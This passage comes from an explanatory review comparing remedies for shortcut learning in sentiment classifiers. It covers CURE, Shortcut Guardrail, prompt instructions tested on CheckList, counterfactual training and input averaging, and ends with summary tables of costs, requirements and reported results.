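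The balanced reviews that Kocak and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution come from the same source as the training reviews. The experiment therefore shows that CURE helps when the mix of topics changes, but not that a model trained on film reviews will do better on product reviews. In a short test on a Llama model with a billion parameters, CURE improved results by 3.2 points on IMDb and 0.3 on Yelp.

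The method adds about 2% to RoBERTa's parameter count, and classifying a review still takes about one millisecond. Training takes about 59 milliseconds per review, compared with 11 for ordinary training and more than 600 for RAZOR. These figures leave out the one-time step of generating concept labels with GPT-4o. Seven people rated ten of the IMDb labels, and 70% of their ratings were above the midpoint of the scale.

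A concept can also be real evidence of sentiment. Most IMDb reviews that GPT-4o labelled as being about humour were positive, and a reviewer who dwells on a film's humour has probably enjoyed it. Removing that concept could therefore deprive the model of useful information. Kocak and colleagues allow for this with a setting that strengthens the concept instead of removing it, but someone still has to decide which concepts are shortcuts.

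### Adding a small module after deployment

*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (2026), by Jiayi Li, Shijie Tang and colleagues, describes Shortcut Guardrail, a method that requires neither the original training data nor advance knowledge of the shortcut. The method uses gradients to find the words that most affect a trained model's predictions. It then trains a small set of additional weights (a LoRA module) to give a text a similar representation with or without any one word. The paper reports better results on sentiment classification, toxicity detection and inference when the data differ from the training data.

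This is convenient for someone who has downloaded a trained classifier. But both "free" and "boring" may have a large effect on the prediction for "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Removing "free" should barely change how a model represents the sentence, while removing "boring" should change it. The risk of mistaking a genuine sentiment word for a shortcut is greater in short texts, which may contain no other complaint. UNMASK had a similar difficulty on SST-2 and IMDb, where it selected only patterns of genuine sentiment words. Users of Shortcut Guardrail should therefore check that it hasn't made the model less sensitive to real changes of opinion, and contrast sets are well suited to this.

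### Describing the expected behaviour in the prompt

With a large model, the simplest option may be to state the rule in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, wrote an instruction for every behaviour in the CheckList sentiment suite (for example, that nationality should not affect the sentiment) and added the whole list to the prompt. They scored the models by the same harmonic mean of SST-2 accuracy and test-suite pass rate that they used for fine-tuned BERT. The last two columns show scores when the prompt omits either the instruction for the behaviour being tested or all the instructions in its class.

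| Model | No instructions | All instructions | Tested behaviour left out | Its class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters) | 80.21 | 83.99 | 84.06 | 83.41 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) | 90.76 | 89.85 | 89.91 | 89.53 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion) | 82.13 | 84.08 | 82.94 | 82.84 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 89.18 | 87.13 | 85.67 | 86.30 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 93.07 | 89.40 | 87.05 | 88.77 |

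The instructions helped two of these models and hurt the other three, including ChatGPT, which had the best score without them. ChatGPT did even worse, at 78.04, when it also had to state which instructions applied and why. Flan-T5-Large did just as well without the relevant instruction, so its gain can't have come from following that instruction.

BERT models fine-tuned on a mixture of SST-2 and test-suite examples scored 94.2 on behaviours covered by the training, but only 80.1 when the training left out the whole class of behaviours. ChatGPT scored 93.07 without instructions or either kind of training, so switching to a stronger model may improve results on these tests more than fine-tuning a weaker one. However, the suite does not test for genre shortcuts, and an instruction that suits GPT-3.5 may affect a current model differently.

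### Choosing a remedy

The choice between editing the training data and editing the input can depend on how many texts need classifying. Averaging over two actors' names requires one edited version and two model calls per review. After 1,700 reviews, it has required as many edits as a counterfactual training set of 1,700 would have, and each further review requires another edit and two more calls. Averaging therefore suits small jobs, models that can't be retrained, and shortcuts that a simple rule can edit.

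A remedy for one shortcut can also make another worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that edits cover only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that a model may rely more on the rest when one is removed. Counterfactual examples have an advantage here because every word the editor leaves unchanged appears equally often under both labels.

Counterfactual training is still the best-supported choice for a small encoder that will classify many reviews. CURE is worth trying if the main concern is a changing mix of topics. With a large model that already does well, it makes sense to test for the suspected shortcut first, and to try prompts or averaging before retraining.

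| Method | What the user must know about the shortcut | Labels needed | Access to weights | Extra cost per prediction | How far the gain on sentiment was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human counterfactual examples | Nothing in advance | Sentiment labels for originals and revisions | Yes | None | Revised reviews, contrast sets and other domains, mostly with encoders |
| CoBA | Nothing in advance | Sentiment labels | Yes | None | Original test sets for four models, revised reviews for BERT only |
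| Alignment penalty | The shortcut, with examples marked for it | Sentiment and shortcut labels | Yes | None | Two planted shortcuts in SST-2, with mixed results |
| Averaging over edited inputs | The shortcut and its possible values | None | No, but one version needs token probabilities | An edit and a model call for each additional value | Not tested on sentiment |
| CURE | Nothing in advance, but GPT-4o must label concepts | Sentiment and concept labels | Yes | Almost none | IMDb and Yelp reviews with balanced topics, from the same sources |
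| Shortcut Guardrail | Nothing in advance | No shortcut labels or original training data | Yes | A small added module | Sentiment data that differ from the training data |
| Instructions in the prompt | The behaviour to ask for | None | No | A longer prompt | SST-2 and CheckList, including behaviours left out of the prompt, with mixed results |
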